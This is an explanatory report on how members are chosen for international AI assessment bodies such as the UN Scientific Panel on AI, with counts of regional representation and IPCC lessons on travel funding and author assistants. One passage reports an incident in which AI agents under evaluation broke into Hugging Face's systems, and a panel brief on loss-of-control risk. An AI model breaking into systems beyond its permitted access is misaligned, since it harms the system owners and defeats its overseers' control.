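# Capacity building, balanced participation and pay for experts in international AI assessment bodies

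## What are international AI expert bodies, and who decides who joins them?

An international AI expert body is a permanent or temporary group of specialists who weigh the evidence on artificial intelligence for governments but do not make rules. Its main product is an assessment, a report that reviews existing research for policymakers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has the broadest mandate of these bodies. The United Nations General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026.

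An international AI expert body can appoint a researcher from a poorly funded university as easily as one from a rich university, but the appointment brings no money. Someone has to pay for flights, the weeks the researcher spends reading and drafting instead of teaching, access to journals, and the kind of research assistant a colleague at a richer university already has. If nobody pays, the researcher may be a member but take little part in the work. How serious this problem is depends on what the body requires of its members and how they were chosen.

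### The UN Panel's design

The UN General Assembly created the UN Panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Members serve for three years in their personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or employer. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Each year they must give governments one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe what the evidence implies for policy but cannot tell governments what to do. They may also write thematic briefs when they see a need.

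The members present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties. The Assembly set up the Dialogue in the same resolution. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country (the UN's usual term for lower- and middle-income states), and up to three vice-chairs.

No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. Candidates must disclose any conflict of interest, meaning a financial, professional or personal tie that could affect their impartiality, and must continue to do so after appointment. They must also commit to "participate substantially" in meetings, drafting and reviewing, whether they have a large laboratory or none.

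Governments disagreed about how much say they should have over the UN Panel. Tony Oweke describes the negotiations in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. By his account, the bloc wanted governments to give the UN Panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries largely prevailed. Neither governments nor the UN approve the UN Panel's text, though UN secretariat staff provide logistical and other support.

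The Assembly also did not write rules of procedure. Oweke attributes this to political expediency, since governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles. The members must therefore decide how to divide the drafting, select evidence and settle disagreements. On the day of the appointments, the British representative urged them to agree on such procedures and publish them.

### From 2,600 applications to 40 names

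Selection started with an open call that ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, so roughly one applicant in 65 got a seat. Governments could also nominate candidates, and the Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to give their nominations "due consideration". That wording looks like a compromise between the two negotiating camps, and it doesn't specify how much weight a nomination carries.

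Three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates, according to Secretary-General António Guterres in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. They were the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The resolution set the criteria: outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, balance by geography and gender, and a spread of countries at different levels of technological development.

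On 4 February 2026 Guterres announced that he had sent his list to the Assembly (Capital FM, *UN chief submits list of individuals for AI scientific panel*, 2026). The list had 40 names for 40 seats, and the Assembly voted on it as a whole, so a government that disliked one candidate could only vote against the whole list or abstain. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member, whose links to Russian state institutions it saw as a possible conflict of interest. In effect, the Secretary-General and the reviewing offices chose the members, and the Assembly ratified their choice.

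It did so on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN record of the meeting. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States had asked for the recorded vote. AP (2026) reported that its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the UN Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained of "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

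The charge of overreach is hard to reconcile with the resolution, because the UN Panel cannot make or even recommend rules. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because although the call, the criteria and the number of applicants are public, neither the FAQ nor Guterres's statement explains how reviewers weighed expertise against region or gender when cutting 2,600 applicants to 40. The 40 selected were 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regional groups, though one can infer little about members' resources or employers from their regions.

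### What the members have produced

The members held their first meeting online on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Guterres told them that they had "a few months" to settle their working methods, form working groups and deliver an assessment (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). They met in person in Madrid in April. On 1 July, 120 days after their first meeting, they released a preliminary report covering seven fields, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety.

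When it announced the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) expected more than 30 of its members to attend the first Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. A member who went to both cities made two international trips in about three months and had a report to draft between them.

A first thematic brief followed on 21 September. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concludes that stopping that incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents. The members' workload therefore includes responding quickly to events as well as producing the yearly report.

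The first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Members must present their findings at the second Global Dialogue, which takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). That leaves about ten months between the two reports.

Politics around the UN Panel has meanwhile become more divided. On 25 November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution on AI governance that also deals with support for the UN Panel and the Dialogue. The United States and the European Union objected. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while *Зампостпреда при ООН* reports 42 in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, which expected the full Assembly to take up the draft in December. Zambia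 abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. The UN Panel faces much the same difficulty, though Zambia's complaint concerned only the Dialogue.

### Other bodies, newer and older

The International AI Safety Report is the project most similar to the UN Panel, though its scope is narrower. It covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways of managing those risks. It grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Bengio chairs the report as well. More than 100 experts contributed to each of the first two full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026. About 30 governments, along with the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. The chair was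 responsible for the writing, and no global assembly voted on any of the authors. The secretariat is part of a British government institute.

The European Union has a scientific panel under the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, selects the members for their expertise and requires them to be independent of companies that provide AI systems. In 2025 it invited applications for up to 60 places. Panel members work closer to enforcement than those on the UN Panel do. They advise the Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models and can send it a formal alert when they suspect that a model poses a systemic risk, after which the Commission decides what to do.

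Both have older models in environmental science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assesses climate research in cycles of six to seven years. Governments nominate most of the candidate authors and elect a bureau of scientists, which selects from the candidates. Governments also approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, does similar work on nature, and its assessments take about three years. There too, governments help set the questions and approve the summaries, while experts judge the evidence.

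Oweke thinks that heavy government involvement can damage an assessment's scientific credibility, but that complete isolation from governments can make it irrelevant. The IPCC and IPBES accept slow, negotiated procedures in return for governments' sense of ownership. The UN Panel is fast and independent, but it has to earn that sense of ownership in another way, most obviously by having members from every region.

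### Costs, time and capacity

"Funding participation" can mean very different things. Suppose the UN Panel appoints a lecturer who teaches four courses at a public university with a small budget.

Repaying costs means covering her expenses for the work: the flight to Madrid, the visa, and a subsistence allowance (a daily sum for food and lodging). At best, she breaks even. Someone still has to teach her courses while she is away, and she still drafts at night.

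Paying experts for their time, or remuneration, goes further than covering their travel costs. It may take the form of an honorarium or a buyout. An honorarium is a fixed, usually modest payment for work the expert does on top of her regular job, and it does not try to match market wages. A buyout pays her university to release her from part of her working hours. Either can create a tie to whoever pays, which makes remuneration a more sensitive subject than travel funding.

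Capacity building is funding, training, equipment or access that lets people and institutions do work they could not do before. For the lecturer, it might be a research assistant, a journal subscription or computing time to test a model. People who sit on no panel can also receive it. In November 2026 Guterres counted 27 centres of excellence in a UN-supported network for cooperation on AI capacity and said he had proposed a global fund for AI capacity building, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Such centres may well produce the candidates of 2032, but they do not help a current member who has a chapter due in March.

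These forms of support are poor substitutes for one another. A generous travel budget will not help an expert whose head of department refuses her leave, and a good salary for panel work will not make up for a lack of research on AI in her country.

### Why balance matters

Balanced participation means that seats and actual influence on the work are spread fairly across countries and regions. Supporters usually argue that it makes a body more legitimate and broadens its knowledge.

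Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who first chaired the IPCC, argued in its early years that participation mattered for legitimacy, because many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. Diplomats made similar points when the Assembly appointed the UN Panel. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, asked for these countries' fair inclusion in shaping AI governance, and Iran insisted that their voice be heard. European governments instead emphasized that the UN Panel's legitimacy depended on scientific excellence and independence.

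Statements like these show what governments demand, but a record of what they later trust is stronger evidence. Participation is not enough by itself to win a government's trust. Two Americans sit on the UN Panel, and the United States voted against it.

One argument for broad membership is that a group drawn from a few rich countries will miss things. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) noted in its preliminary report that AI systems still struggle to perform well across languages and cultures, and that the computing power, data and expertise for evaluating them are mostly where companies build them. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the skills to assess the most capable models. A tester who works only in English will not find out how a chatbot answers a dangerous question in Wolof. In November 2026, Guterres cited the panel members' recommendation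 that countries test AI in their own languages because safeguards are weaker in minority languages, as the Vietnamese newspaper Tin Tức reported in *LHQ kêu gọi hợp tác thiết lập các cơ chế kiểm soát*.

The UN Panel's job is to review existing research, so a member from a country with few AI researchers cannot summarise studies that nobody has carried out. She can still find work that others overlook, in local languages or in government reports, and object when colleagues generalise from American data.

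The two arguments also imply different standards for membership. A government that mainly wants its region on the list may be satisfied with a member in name only. But a member adds knowledge only if they have the time and means to read the drafts, write some of them and critique the rest.

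## How uneven is participation, and what causes it?

The UN Panel has members from all five UN regions, but so would a panel of 36 Western Europeans and one person from each of the other four. A more useful measure compares a group's share of the seats with its share of the world's population:

representation ratio = share of seats ÷ share of world population

A ratio of 1 means a group has as many seats as its size would suggest, 0.5 means half as many, and 2 means twice as many.

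The measure works better for continents and large blocs than for single countries. Each of the UN Panel's 40 seats is 2.5% of the total, so no panel of that size could bring the ratios of both India and Saint Kitts and Nevis close to 1. Each country has one national on the Panel, but India's ratio is 0.14, while Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state with fewer than 50,000 people, has a ratio above 4,000.

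### Counting the UN Panel by passport and by workplace

The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists one nationality for each of the 40 members. If "developing" covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Asia (including Türkiye but not Israel, Japan or South Korea), then 21 members, or 52.5%, are nationals of developing countries. About 84% of the world's people live in those countries, so their share of the panel is roughly 0.6 times their share of the population. This definition is generous, since four of the 21 come from Chile, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are all rich by the usual income measures.

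Counting the same people by the country where they mainly work moves seven of the 21 from the developing-country group to the developed-country group. They include Adji Bousso Dieng, from Senegal, who teaches at Princeton; Hoda Heidari, from Iran, who works at Carnegie Mellon; Mennatallah El-Assady, from Egypt, who works at ETH Zurich; and Rita Orji, from Nigeria, who works at Dalhousie University in Canada. No member from a developed country works in a developing one.

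Two more members are hard to assign to a country. Maria Ressa co-founded Rappler, a news site in the Philippines, and is also a professor at Columbia University in New York. Awa Bousso Dramé, from Cabo Verde, runs a company called CoastGIS, whose location the UN does not give. Depending on how one counts these two, 12 to 14 members (30% to 35%) work in developing countries.

| Group | Share of world population | Seats by nationality | Ratio | Seats by workplace | Ratio |
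|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | 84% | 21 | 0.6 | 12–14 | 0.4 |
| Developed countries | 16% | 19 | 3 | 26–28 | 4 |
| Africa | 19% | 8 | 1.1 | 3–4 | 0.4–0.5 |
| United States | 4% | 2 | 1.2 | 8–9 | 5 |

The population shares are rounded UN estimates for 2025. Kherroubi Garcia (2026) did a similar recount in *Tech Futures* and found nine members in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and three in Africa. He seems to have counted Ressa as based in New York, which is defensible.

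Africa's row changes most, from slightly more than its share of seats when people are counted by nationality to less than half its share when they are counted by workplace. Tegawendé Bissyandé is one of the people who account for that drop. He comes from Burkina Faso, where he co-founded an AI research centre called CITADEL and still leads research. He is also a professor at the University of Luxembourg and chief scientist at a security research centre there, according to *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN’s new expert panel*, published by IDRC, a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries. In a statement to AI4D (2026), a network of African AI laboratories, he called it a privilege to be "anchored in both" a European institution and West Africa.

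Which country he should count toward depends on the purpose of the count. His nationality and his work at CITADEL matter most when checking whether any participant knows what AI does in Ouagadougou. But his main employer matters when working out who needs help with journals, computing time or teaching cover, because a university in Luxembourg can presumably provide all of that.

Even counting members by where they work overstates how many need support. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is an Ethiopian who works in Kenya, but he leads a Microsoft laboratory. Excluding him and the members in China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, only seven to nine of the 40 members work for developing-country institutions that may be short of money.

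One critique of the UN Panel, Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, goes further, claiming that more than two thirds of the members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there. That would be at least 27 of the 40 members. The UN lists 19 as nationals of developed countries, so at least eight of the other 21 would need a second nationality from the Global North. Some may have one (IDRC calls Orji Canadian, while the UN lists her as Nigerian), but the UN publishes only one nationality per member, and the essay names nobody and gives no method. It also gives the number of countries as 40, when it is 37. The claim about nationality is therefore unproven, though the proportion would be about right for where members work, since 26 to 28 of them (65% to 70%) work in developed countries.

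The essay's underlying complaint is that countries gain seats through emigrants while their universities and laboratories stay weak. Kherroubi Garcia is less worried, because people who move abroad keep their knowledge of home and add to it. That seems a fair answer for a panel that reviews evidence, but it doesn't help the universities those people left.

Some people would rather divide a group's share of seats by its share of AI researchers than by its share of population, because they think an expert body should reflect where the expertise is. No agreed census of AI researchers exists, partly because it is unclear whether to count company engineers, or the lawyers and economists who study AI. Even without one, we can calculate that Africa's three seats by workplace would be proportionate if it employed 7.5% of the world's AI researchers. If it employed 1%, the ratio would be 7.5, and Africa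 would look heavily over-represented, although the same three seats give it a ratio of 0.4 by population.

Whether Africa has too few seats or too many can depend on the denominator, which may be its number of researchers or its population. The researcher ratio is the right one for asking whether selectors passed over qualified candidates. However, it takes as given the existing spread of money and training, which capacity building is supposed to change. Population is the better denominator for the argument about legitimacy.

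### The writers of the International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists its contributors by affiliation, not nationality, so they can be counted only by where they work. Of the 33 writers below the chair, 30 work for institutions in Europe and North America, two are independent, and one, Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, works for an institution in a developing country. The share of writers who work for institutions in developing countries is therefore 3%, a ratio of about 0.04.

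Four of the 24 senior advisers have affiliations in Latin America or China: Teresa Ludermir in Brazil, Alvaro Soto in Chile, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua University in Beijing. No senior adviser has an affiliation in Africa or South Asia.

The advisory panel that governments nominate looks much more balanced. Of its 29 countries, 14 are developing countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia. But the nominees gave only technical feedback, while the writers and the chair had full discretion over the text. Developing countries make up 48% of the countries on the panel, but account for 17% of the senior advisers and 3% of the writers. A count by nationality would probably show a higher share from developing countries at every level, as it does for the UN Panel, but it seems unlikely to close a gap of that size.

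### Seats and influence at the IPCC

The IPCC has much longer records. Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* reports that about 100 people wrote the first assessment, published in 1990, and that fewer than 20% of them came from institutions in the global south. Quartz's *Who are the IPCC scientists* reports that 68% of the 255 people who wrote the fifth assessment's volume on physical science were from Europe and North America. More than 660 authors from 90 countries are now working on the seventh assessment. Tandon (2025), *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, found that 42% of them work at institutions in the global south, the highest share for any of the IPCC's main assessments, and that half are citizens of countries there.

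Under Tandon's definition of the global south, which includes South Korea and Israel, 58% of the UN Panel's members are from the global south by nationality and 35% to 40% by workplace. The UN Panel's share is therefore higher than the IPCC's by nationality and slightly lower by workplace. The two counts differ by 8 percentage points at the IPCC and around 20 at the UN Panel.

Figures based on workplace are also distorted, because some authors work outside their country of citizenship. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries, among them Kenya and Chile. Only five of the 13 authors at institutions in Saudi Arabia are Saudi citizens. There are also large regional differences within the overall figure. All of Africa has about 70 authors, a ratio of roughly 0.6, while the United Kingdom alone has 59. The southern share is lowest in the physical science group,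 as one would expect if the expensive kinds of research are the hardest to enter.

These figures only count authors. Measuring influence requires looking at the relations between them. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (2016), by Esteve Corbera and colleagues, does this for the fifth assessment's volume on mitigation (ways of limiting climate change). It uses the authors' CVs and social network analysis, which maps ties between people and institutions, to trace where the authors had trained and worked and which of them had published together.

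Corbera points out in *Who writes international climate change reports?* that British and American institutions dominated the training of IPCC authors, even though the IPCC formally listed the authors under a more diverse set of countries. Co-authorship was also very uneven, with a small number of authors regularly writing together.

Both findings suggest that counting seats can overstate how balanced participation is. A newcomer who joins a chapter team where several colleagues have published together for years starts at a disadvantage, because those colleagues already share methods, assumptions and a sense of which papers matter. And if authors from many countries learned the subject at the same few universities, their range of nationalities may bring in fewer new viewpoints than it seems to. CVs cannot show who won an argument over a paragraph, but this method does identify the people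 who were best placed to win.

Hughes, in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), draws on research since 2008 and more than 40 interviews to advise the designers of a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance. She reports that some authors from developing countries have joined at the start of an assessment and dropped out as the demands on their time grew. Their names stay on the chapter, so shares calculated from author lists, including the 42% for the seventh assessment, give an upper limit on participation.

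Hughes also describes how staffing favoured developed countries in the IPCC. Each working group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, an arrangement the UN Panel also uses, but this did not make the two co-chairs equal. The developed-country co-chair's government pays for the technical support unit, a small paid staff that helps the unpaid authors produce the assessment. Historically, nearly all the staff worked at that co-chair's institution, so the developed-country side's scientific outlook and contacts dominated the reports.

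Participation by governments is similarly uneven. Roughly 120 of the IPCC's 195 member governments attend its plenary meetings, and around 40 take an active part in decisions.

### What keeps researchers from taking part

*Participant Diversity*, a chapter on the IPCC, argues that members need a voice in meetings as well as the means to attend them. The obstacles to participation are mostly mundane, and some matter less for AI than they did for climate.

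Lack of time is probably the largest cause of uneven participation. IPCC authors are unpaid, and they need time to learn how an assessment operates as well as to write. Chapter leads from developed countries often receive support from their government or university, sometimes including a research assistant who finds papers and keeps the reference list. Their co-leads from developing countries frequently have no such funds.

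A small research community makes the shortage worse, because international bodies invite the same people. Ludermir sits on the UN Panel and advises the International AI Safety Report. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, another UN Panel member, was listed as India's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel in its July 2025 membership notice. Yoshua Bengio and Bernhard Schölkopf also hold two roles, but they helped found large research institutes in Canada and Germany.

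Access to journals has been a persistent problem at the IPCC. For the 2014 mitigation report, some authors from developing countries relied on chapter colleagues to send them papers. The IPCC planned a library service for the next assessment, but authors still had trouble using it. AI bodies should have fewer access problems, since computer scientists post much of their work free online. But the UN Panel also covers human rights and child safety, and paywalls are more common in law and the social sciences.

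Poor internet connections can exclude people completely. Hughes quotes Julia Steinberger as saying that some authors from developing countries were "cut off from the process altogether" when the pandemic moved IPCC author meetings online. Hughes also cites a 2021 finding that only a few African university libraries have reliable connections, with South Africa's among the best equipped. The UN Panel held its first meeting online, which avoids the cost of flights but can be worse than a long journey for a member with a bad connection.

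Visas get much less attention in the research on assessments, and it is hard to establish how often a refusal has kept an expert away. In 2026 the members' meeting in Madrid and the Global Dialogue in Geneva were both in Europe's Schengen area, where citizens of Uganda, India and South Africa need a visa even for a short visit. A professor who lives in Luxembourg can travel to both cities without applying for one, whatever passport he holds. The 2027 Dialogue in New York falls under American visa rules, which are a separate problem, especially for Iranians.

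The effect of working in English is also easier to explain than to measure. The IPCC drafts its reports in English and translates the finished versions into all the UN languages, which helps readers but comes too late to help authors. An author writing in a third language needs more time for each page, when time is already short, and may miss the chance to object in a fast discussion. Differences in fluency could explain a fair share of what look like differences in rank or confidence.

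Differences in rank also make participation uneven. Hughes found that author teams judge their members by institutional affiliation and publication record, and that this shapes whom they recognise and value as experts. A lecturer from a little-known university may have the same title on the team as a Stanford professor but much less influence. Some IPCC chairs have tried to counter this through the tone they set at meetings and through diversity training. Sixth-assessment authors still described relations within the teams as difficult to navigate.

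Even authors with confidence and plenty of time may lack material to cite. Climate data are lacking for some of the regions most exposed to climate change, and Hughes adds that international journals cover developing countries' concerns less well. Unlike the other barriers, this one cannot be removed within a single assessment by changing a panel's working methods. Corbera thought the small number of authors who had trained in the south might similarly reflect a structural problem that the IPCC cannot address.

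The last of the older causes is the nomination process, which starts before the assessment does. Each government has a contact point that sends author nominations to the IPCC. For the fourth assessment, only half of the contact points in developing countries nominated anyone, compared with over 90% in developed countries. Many contact points in developed countries have support staff and established routines for circulating the call for nominations. Scientists in developing countries have complained that their contact points do not know who the relevant researchers are, or put politics ahead of qualifications. Some have instead applied through an international organisation or a developed country, which helps to explain the gap between authors' citizenships and workplaces.

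The UN Panel avoided much of this problem by letting people apply directly through an open call. People can't apply directly to the Safety Report's advisory panel. In July 2025 the Philippines had not yet named anyone to it, but neither had Australia.

Limited government capacity may also explain which countries missed the vote that appointed the UN Panel. Of the UN's 193 members, 72 did not take part, and Envoy reports that small island states and smaller African countries were disproportionately absent. The essay interprets this as quiet dissatisfaction, but it seems at least as likely that missions with only a handful of diplomats had other meetings to attend.

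### Computing power and access to models

AI adds difficulties that climate research did not have in the same form. A climate scientist in Senegal can observe climate change where she lives, but an AI researcher there may see little AI use. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. Where few people use AI, local researchers have fewer effects on schools, jobs or elections to document, so a panel has less to review.

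Computing power is even more concentrated, because it follows investment. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, according to the same report, and no university can match that. Danish (2026), of the South Centre, a policy institute that developing countries set up, writes in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* that most developing countries are falling behind in AI infrastructure and skills. He asks the UN Panel to assess how access to the most advanced models is changing.

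Lacking access to a data centre matters even for members who only review studies, because they have to judge work by people who have that access. It is hard to spot the weak point in a test of a large model without ever having run such a test.

In 2026 access to the newest models came to depend on US government decisions as well as money. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, eight days after the UN Panel's preliminary report. The US government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their hacking abilities.

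Restrictions like these also shut out most researchers in rich countries, so they do not simply divide north from south. But early access requires contacts at an American company and the trust of the American government. A lecturer in Kampala would probably find both harder to get than a lecturer in Boston, and money for computing time would not change that.

### Does geographic balance lower scientific quality?

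One objection to geographic criteria is that they get in the way of choosing the best people. The limit of two members per nationality almost certainly kept out some Americans with stronger research records than some of the people the UN appointed. The objection is arithmetically correct, because if candidates are ranked on a single scale, adding a constraint cannot raise the average score of those chosen and will usually lower it.

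The size of the fall depends on the number of strong candidates for each seat. With about 65 applicants per seat, the selectors should have had room to insist on outstanding expertise, which the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* listed first. This ratio is limited evidence, though, because the UN has not said how many well-qualified people applied from each region. The selectors may have had little choice in regions with few AI researchers.

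Defenders of geographic balance mostly reject ranking experts on a single scale. They argue that an assessment is a joint product, and that the tenth specialist in machine learning adds less to it than the first person who knows how clinics in Uganda use AI. They also argue that the usual scale measures resources as well as ability. IPCC support staff check nominees by affiliation and publication record, and both improve with a light teaching load and a good computing budget. This second argument seems weaker than the first, because a panel needs people who can judge the evidence now and cannot appoint someone for the career she would have had with more money.

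The UN Panel's membership weakens the objection further. Four or five of its eight African members work outside Africa, and Princeton, ETH Zurich and other leading universities had already hired several of them on academic grounds. Princeton University's *Two Computer Scientists Named to U.N. Panel on Artificial Intelligence* reports the appointments of Dieng, whom the UN lists under Senegal, and Aleksandra Korolova, whom it lists under Latvia. To achieve a spread of nationalities, the selectors mostly gave up some day-to-day connection with the listed countries rather than academic standing.

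Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias a report. They examine government comments on drafts of the IPCC's latest summary on mitigation. Such bias would come from nationality itself, not from lower standards. The risk should be smaller at the UN Panel, where governments do not approve the text, but a member can still hear from her own government informally.

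There is little direct evidence on how the mix of authors affects the quality of assessments. The share of IPCC authors from the global South has more than doubled since 1990, so researchers could compare errors or reviewers' complaints between chapters with different mixes. Until someone does, estimates of any loss in quality will be guesses.

The objection is strongest when a body appoints someone for balance and she then has no time to contribute. The body can choose someone with more time, who will often work at a richer institution, or find money to free up some of her time.

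## Which kinds of capacity building help researchers take part?

The older panels, the IPCC and IPBES, began by paying for plane tickets, which are easy to budget for and audit. They have since tried providing research assistants, journal access, training, fellowships and scholarships, each of which addresses a different barrier. Most of the evidence on how well these measures work comes from asking participants what they thought. Almost nobody has compared researchers who received support with similar researchers who did not.

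### Travel

The IPCC created its Trust Fund, which is financed by contributions, after delegates from developing countries complained about how many people they needed in order to participate. According to Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025), in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, the fund pays for travel to meetings of governments, the bureau, lead authors and other experts. It also pays to publish the summaries for policymakers and translate them into the UN languages.

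Government delegates and experts qualify if they come from a developing country or an "economy in transition", a UN term that mostly covers formerly communist states. The IPCC's secretariat books the travel.

Travel funding removes the most obvious barrier, the cost of getting to meetings. The share of IPCC authors working at institutions in the global south has more than doubled since 1990, and Hughes and colleagues list travel funding among the causes. They also list the IPCC's rule that every chapter must have at least one lead author from a developing country, and normally two or more. The two worked together, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. The rule would probably have achieved little alone, because the IPCC could have met it by appointing authors who never came to meetings.

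The fund's success is limited to attendance. Yamineva (2017), in *Lessons from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on inclusiveness across geographies*, distinguished access to the IPCC from active participation in it. She later told Hughes and colleagues that "inclusive access arrangements do not necessarily and automatically lead to inclusive participation".

The IPCC's approval sessions, for example, last five days. Governments decide by consensus, so a determined objection from one country can change a sentence if its delegate is present. Sessions often run over, and delegates travelling on Trust Fund money have had to leave before the end. Negotiators tend to leave the hardest disputes until last, so these delegates probably miss the most important part. Changeable tickets and a few more days of subsistence allowance would fix this fairly cheaply.

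A travel fund would not remove every reason that some developing countries stay silent in IPCC decisions. Those that do speak up include Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia, whose governments have large ministries and many specialists at home who can read a draft before the meeting. A travel fund cannot provide that support to other countries.

*Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings of 12 outside experts who reviewed IPBES between March and October 2025. The reviewers found that experts, early-career fellows and representatives of Indigenous peoples often had to raise their own money to attend the plenary, where governments approve IPBES's work, and that this burden was uneven across regions. They recommended that governments set aside money for equitable participation when they approve the budget.

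A panel can also meet near the people it wants to involve. An IPCC meeting in a developing country lets local researchers meet the authors, but many countries have no venue for hundreds of authors and their support staff. The UN Panel is small enough for a university in Kampala or Dhaka to host.

### Assistants for authors

Authors who attend the meetings still have work to do at home. In the IPCC's fifth assessment, which ended in 2014, reviewers sent in more than 136,000 comments, and the chapter teams had to answer every one in writing.

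Two of the three working groups, those on climate impacts and on mitigation, responded by recruiting assistants called chapter scientists, who managed references, checked numbers and collected replies to reviewers. *Chapter scientists in the IPCC AR5* (Schulte-Uebbing, Hansen and colleagues, 2015) describes how the scheme worked and what the assistants thought of it.

The assistant scheme had very little money at first. The working groups advertised an unpaid position that assistants would do from their own institutions, taking at least a third of full-time hours for two and a half years. The impacts group found money for assistants' travel to author meetings. Some chapter leads used their own grants or government funding to hire assistants directly, who then joined the same scheme.

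Any chapter team could ask for an assistant. This was the main improvement on earlier assessments, in which only authors with their own funding had help. The organisers chose applicants for their expertise, motivation and available time, and tried to balance regions and genders.

In August 2014 Schulte-Uebbing and colleagues surveyed all 59 chapter scientists. Of the 38 who replied, about 25 had paid positions and 13 were volunteers.

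| | Paid assistants | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| From developing countries or economies in transition | 8% | 54% |
| Weekly hours | 56% worked 14 hours or more | About two thirds worked under 6 hours |
| Stayed for the whole assessment | 50% | 85% |

About two of the 25 paid assistants came from developing countries or economies in transition, compared with seven of the 13 volunteers. The open call therefore reached people whom chapter leads had not found themselves. But most volunteers gave less than half of the about 13 hours a week that a third of a full-time job would take.

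Paid assistants could do much more, but they generally worked at the same institute as their chapter lead. As a result, chapters with well-funded leads still got the most help, although the scheme narrowed the gap.

The retention figures are surprising, since one would expect pay to keep people in a post. Those who left had usually found another job. There were only 13 volunteers, so if two had decided differently, their retention rate would have changed by 15 percentage points. A volunteer who gives three hours a week also has less reason to resign than someone with a half-time post.

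More than 80% of the assistants in the scheme rated their experience as positive or highly positive, and about a third also contributed text to a chapter. Joyashree Roy, who led a chapter on mitigation, said her assistant's literature searches and consistency checks had greatly improved the chapter.

This is decent evidence that assistants save authors time, but Schulte-Uebbing and colleagues had been chapter scientists themselves, and a third of the assistants did not reply. The team also did not test whether authors from developing countries wrote more, or stayed longer, in chapters that had an assistant, so the results provide little evidence about balanced participation.

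The scheme also had practical problems. About 15% of the assistants missed author meetings because they lacked travel money. Half of those who missed meetings belonged to the impacts group, which had arranged travel money for everyone, so perhaps some never heard about it. Others complained that their responsibilities were unclear, although both working groups had written them down.

The working group on physical science declined to take part in the scheme, citing worries about confidentiality, impartiality and equity, among other things. At least 11 of its 29 chapter leads had an assistant anyway. Without the scheme, only authors who could find their own assistant had one, which seems worse for equity than taking part would have been.

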